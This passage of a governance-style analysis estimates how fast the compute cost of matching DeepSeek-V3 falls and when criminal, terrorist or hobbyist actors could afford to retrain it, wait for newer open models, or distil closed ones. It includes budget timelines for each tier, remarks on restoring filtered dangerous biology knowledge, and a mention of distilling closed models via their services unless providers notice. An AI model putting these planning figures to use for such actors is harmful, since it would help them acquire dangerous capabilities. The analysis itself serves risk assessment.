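k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. To separate the two, the paper estimates k from three families of Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k is 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This result depends heavily on k. The annual factor is 4 using only the Llama 2 family and 20 using only Llama 3.1, and the full range is 1 to 50. The calculation leaves out models that developers distilled from stronger ones.

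*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. It comes from the technical governance team at MIRI, a US non-profit that studies AI risk. For each level on a benchmark index, the paper finds the models that set a new low for the compute used to reach that level, and fits a line through them. The median rate for 2023–2025 was a 16-fold reduction per year, while an average with subjective weights gave about 60-fold. MIRI's own forecast was a 20-fold reduction per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

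Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, partly because followers can use distillation. MIRI's method includes distilled models and the benefits of RL, but for the most part it counts only pretraining compute. It also ignores the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer each question. These choices make recent models appear to need less compute than they do.

Readers of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on LessWrong raised other problems. One argued that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, both widely seen as inefficient, produced most of the result. When the post's author removed both models, the estimate fell from 60 times a year to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic also noted that developers increasingly train for the benchmarks, which would make catch-up look faster than it is. However, a comparison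 of two Alibaba models supports rapid progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the compute.

All these studies infer progress from models that developers chose to build. According to *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*, this makes the estimates too low if the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, and too high if they use the least. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article by one of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate, says the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of what the 2024 paper found. The article's best guess for all training is still 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

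Catch-up is the more relevant measure for an actor who wants to match an old model, because they can use distillation too. But MIRI's line tracks the most efficient developer in the world at each date, and a criminal group on its first attempt would be much less efficient.

### Matching DeepSeek-V3 after two years

These gains don't alter the compute ratio on V3 itself. They reduce the cost of training a different model that is equally good. If the cost at release is $6.2 million for one successful run and the efficiency gain is g times a year, the cost after t years is:

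cost = $6.2 million ÷ gᵗ

In December 2026, two years after V3's release, pretraining an equivalent model would cost about $690,000 if the cost falls 3-fold a year (6.2 million ÷ 9) and $170,000 if it falls 6-fold a year (6.2 million ÷ 36). The table shows when the cost falls to the top of each tier's budget, so that the actor could pay for 100% of an equivalent model's pretraining.

| Budget | Actor tier with this upper limit | At 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
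|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Criminal group | At release | At release |
| $1 million | Terrorist group | August 2026 | About the end of 2025 |
| $100,000 | Hobbyist community | September 2028 | April 2027 |
| $10,000 | Lone hobbyist | November 2030 | July 2028 |

Both kinds of state could pay for the run at release, and so could well-funded firms, except those with only $1 million, which would have to wait as long as the richest terrorist group. Using the H100's October price of $2.74 instead of $2 delays each later date by about three months at the slower rate and about two months at the faster one.

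The dates depend heavily on the rate of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a range that starts at no progress, and at that rate the last three rows would never reach 100%. At MIRI's median of 16-fold a year, the run would already cost $24,000.

Recent releases make it plausible that the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 3 to 6 a year. Arcee's Trinity Large beat DeepSeek-V3's reported scores about 13 months later with 40% of its compute, which implies a factor of at least 2.3 a year. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 3 billion active parameters, scores 145 in Epoch AI's table, against 133 for V3's base model. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, pretraining took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of V3's. That implies a factor of at least 4 a year over 14 months, although it compares a finished model with a base model.

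Both newer models came from professional teams, and the dates in the table cover only the final run. Cheaper compute does little to reduce a programme's other costs, such as salaries.

### Whether an old base benefits too

An actor who keeps training V3 gets only some of these gains, because V3's architecture and size are already set and changing them can take a lot of retraining. For example, DeepSeek trained on 944 billion tokens to introduce a new form of attention.

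Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggest that much past progress came from changes of this kind. They trained small models with old and new methods and extrapolated the results to larger ones. Two changes accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch to the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) and a better balance between model size and data. Both changes helped more at larger scales, so developers with more compute gained more from them.

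V3 already has a transformer design, and its developer knew about the need to balance model size and training data, so an actor can't get those gains again. Most of the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as better optimisers, each saved less than half the compute. Their gains also overlapped, so together they made training 7.9 times as efficient as the oldest design, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. But the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to 10²³, so the conclusion is uncertain for models the size of V3.

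Better data can help an older base model, because any model can train on it. *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that data probably accounts for most of the efficiency gains. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, it would have risen a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems far too much for the differences in their designs to explain. Distillation also works on an existing model. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

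Improvements in fine-tuning and RL carry over most directly. The same article cites estimates that individual techniques of this kind are equivalent to 5 to 30 times as much training compute, and that early reasoning models gained about a factor of ten on science and mathematics benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 showed that such a technique can greatly improve an existing base model.

An old base model therefore probably gains less than the headline rates for pretraining when the actor wants broad ability, but it may gain more when RL can train a specific skill. Restoring filtered knowledge is harder, because developers who filter dangerous biology out of their data have no reason to produce better public datasets about it. An actor may have to prepare the text without their help.

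### Waiting for the next free model

An actor can also wait and download a better model later. Epoch AI estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up slightly from three in its previous analysis. It rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one.

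The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in its cyber tests, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The true gap may be larger than Epoch AI's overall figure, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

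Even so, most actors would gain less general ability by training an open model than by waiting a few months for a better one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the leading models' capability score rises by 0.55 a year. If open models keep pace, its formula gives the waiting time that would bring the same improvement as added training at a compute ratio of r:

waiting time in years = 0.168 × ln(1 + r) ÷ 0.55

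| Budget spent on DeepSeek-V3 | Compute ratio | Equivalent wait |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.16% | 4 hours |
| $1 million | 16% | 17 days |
| $6.2 million | 100% | 2.5 months |
| $100 million | 1,600% | 10 months |

This rough calculation treats added training as more of the same general pretraining and uses a value of k from Llama models. Using the values from the three Llama families would shorten the waits by up to 29% or lengthen them by up to 19%. Neither change affects the conclusion for small budgets, which is that a hobbyist who wants a generally better model is better off waiting.

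Evidence since V3's release supports the same conclusion. V3's base model scores 133 on Epoch AI's index, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released 16 months later, scores 152. Part of the difference comes from Moonshot's RL, but anyone who downloads the model gets that for free as well. By late October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers had used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which a small gang could afford, and the gang would not have to train anything.

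Waiting is less favourable when the actor wants one specific skill. R1's added training cost $294,000 and more than quadrupled a mathematics score, a gain the formula for general ability would not predict. Waiting also doesn't help if each new model lacks the same filtered knowledge. A stronger model might make better use of a relevant passage in the prompt, but someone would still have to supply the passage. An actor can also do both, by waiting for a new base model and then spending a small budget on training it.

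### If leading developers stopped releasing weights

Some developers already keep their strongest models closed. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through the companies' own services. If every leading developer did this, threat actors would keep the models they had already downloaded but get no more free improvements. An actor with $1 million could then buy only the equivalent of 17 days of general progress, and the limits of the last open base model would matter much more.

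Even an actor who could repeat V3's pretraining every year would fall behind leading models. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, better methods raise the score by about 0.3 a year at constant compute, while leading models gain 0.55. The actor would also have to learn about the new methods, which developers that keep their weights secret might stop publishing. Distilling a closed model through its public service would reduce the disadvantage, unless the provider noticed and stopped it.

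Withholding a model's weights would delay actors with small budgets, mostly during the first few years, because any given level of capability becomes cheaper to reach over time. Under the usual assumptions, a pretraining run like DeepSeek-V4-Pro's cost about $18 million when the model came out in April 2026. If published methods became 3 times more efficient each year, that cost would fall to $1 million around the end of 2028. At 6 times a year, it would get there a year earlier.

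A single developer could also restart the supply of open-weight models. Arcee spent $20 million on its four models, which many companies could afford. A newcomer's model would probably be weaker than the leading closed models, but an actor with little money would still do better to download it than to train an older model.

### Growth in open models' pretraining compute

If new open models keep needing more compute, a fixed budget will cover a smaller share of each one's pretraining cost. The table uses the usual assumptions of $2 an hour and 30% utilisation for leading open models from the past three years.

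| Model | Release | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Compute ratio for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 16% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 18% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 5.7% |

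Compute for leading open-weight models has risen unevenly. Llama 3.1 405B took 47 times as much compute as Llama 2-70B, and no later model in the table comes close to it. Excluding that model, compute grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year from Llama 2-70B to V4-Pro. Compute for DeepSeek's flagship grew by a factor of 2.2 a year between V3 and V4-Pro. Epoch AI puts V4-Pro at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the formula's minimum. If DeepSeek's growth rate continued and rental prices stayed level, $1 million would buy less than 1% of a new DeepSeek flagship's compute from around mid-2028.

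Part of the growth comes from longer training. Epoch AI found that the amount of training text per active parameter in open models has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. Developers train longer to get more ability out of a model that is cheap to run. A model of a given size therefore takes more compute to pretrain, so picking a small model improves a hobbyist's ratio less than it used to.

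However, a threat actor can choose a smaller model than the flagship. DeepSeek released V4-Flash on the same day as V4-Pro, and Epoch AI estimates that pretraining V4-Flash took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than V3. $1 million still buys 21% of that compute. The share of pretraining compute that a budget covers can therefore fall for the largest models but hold steady for smaller ones, as long as developers keep releasing them.
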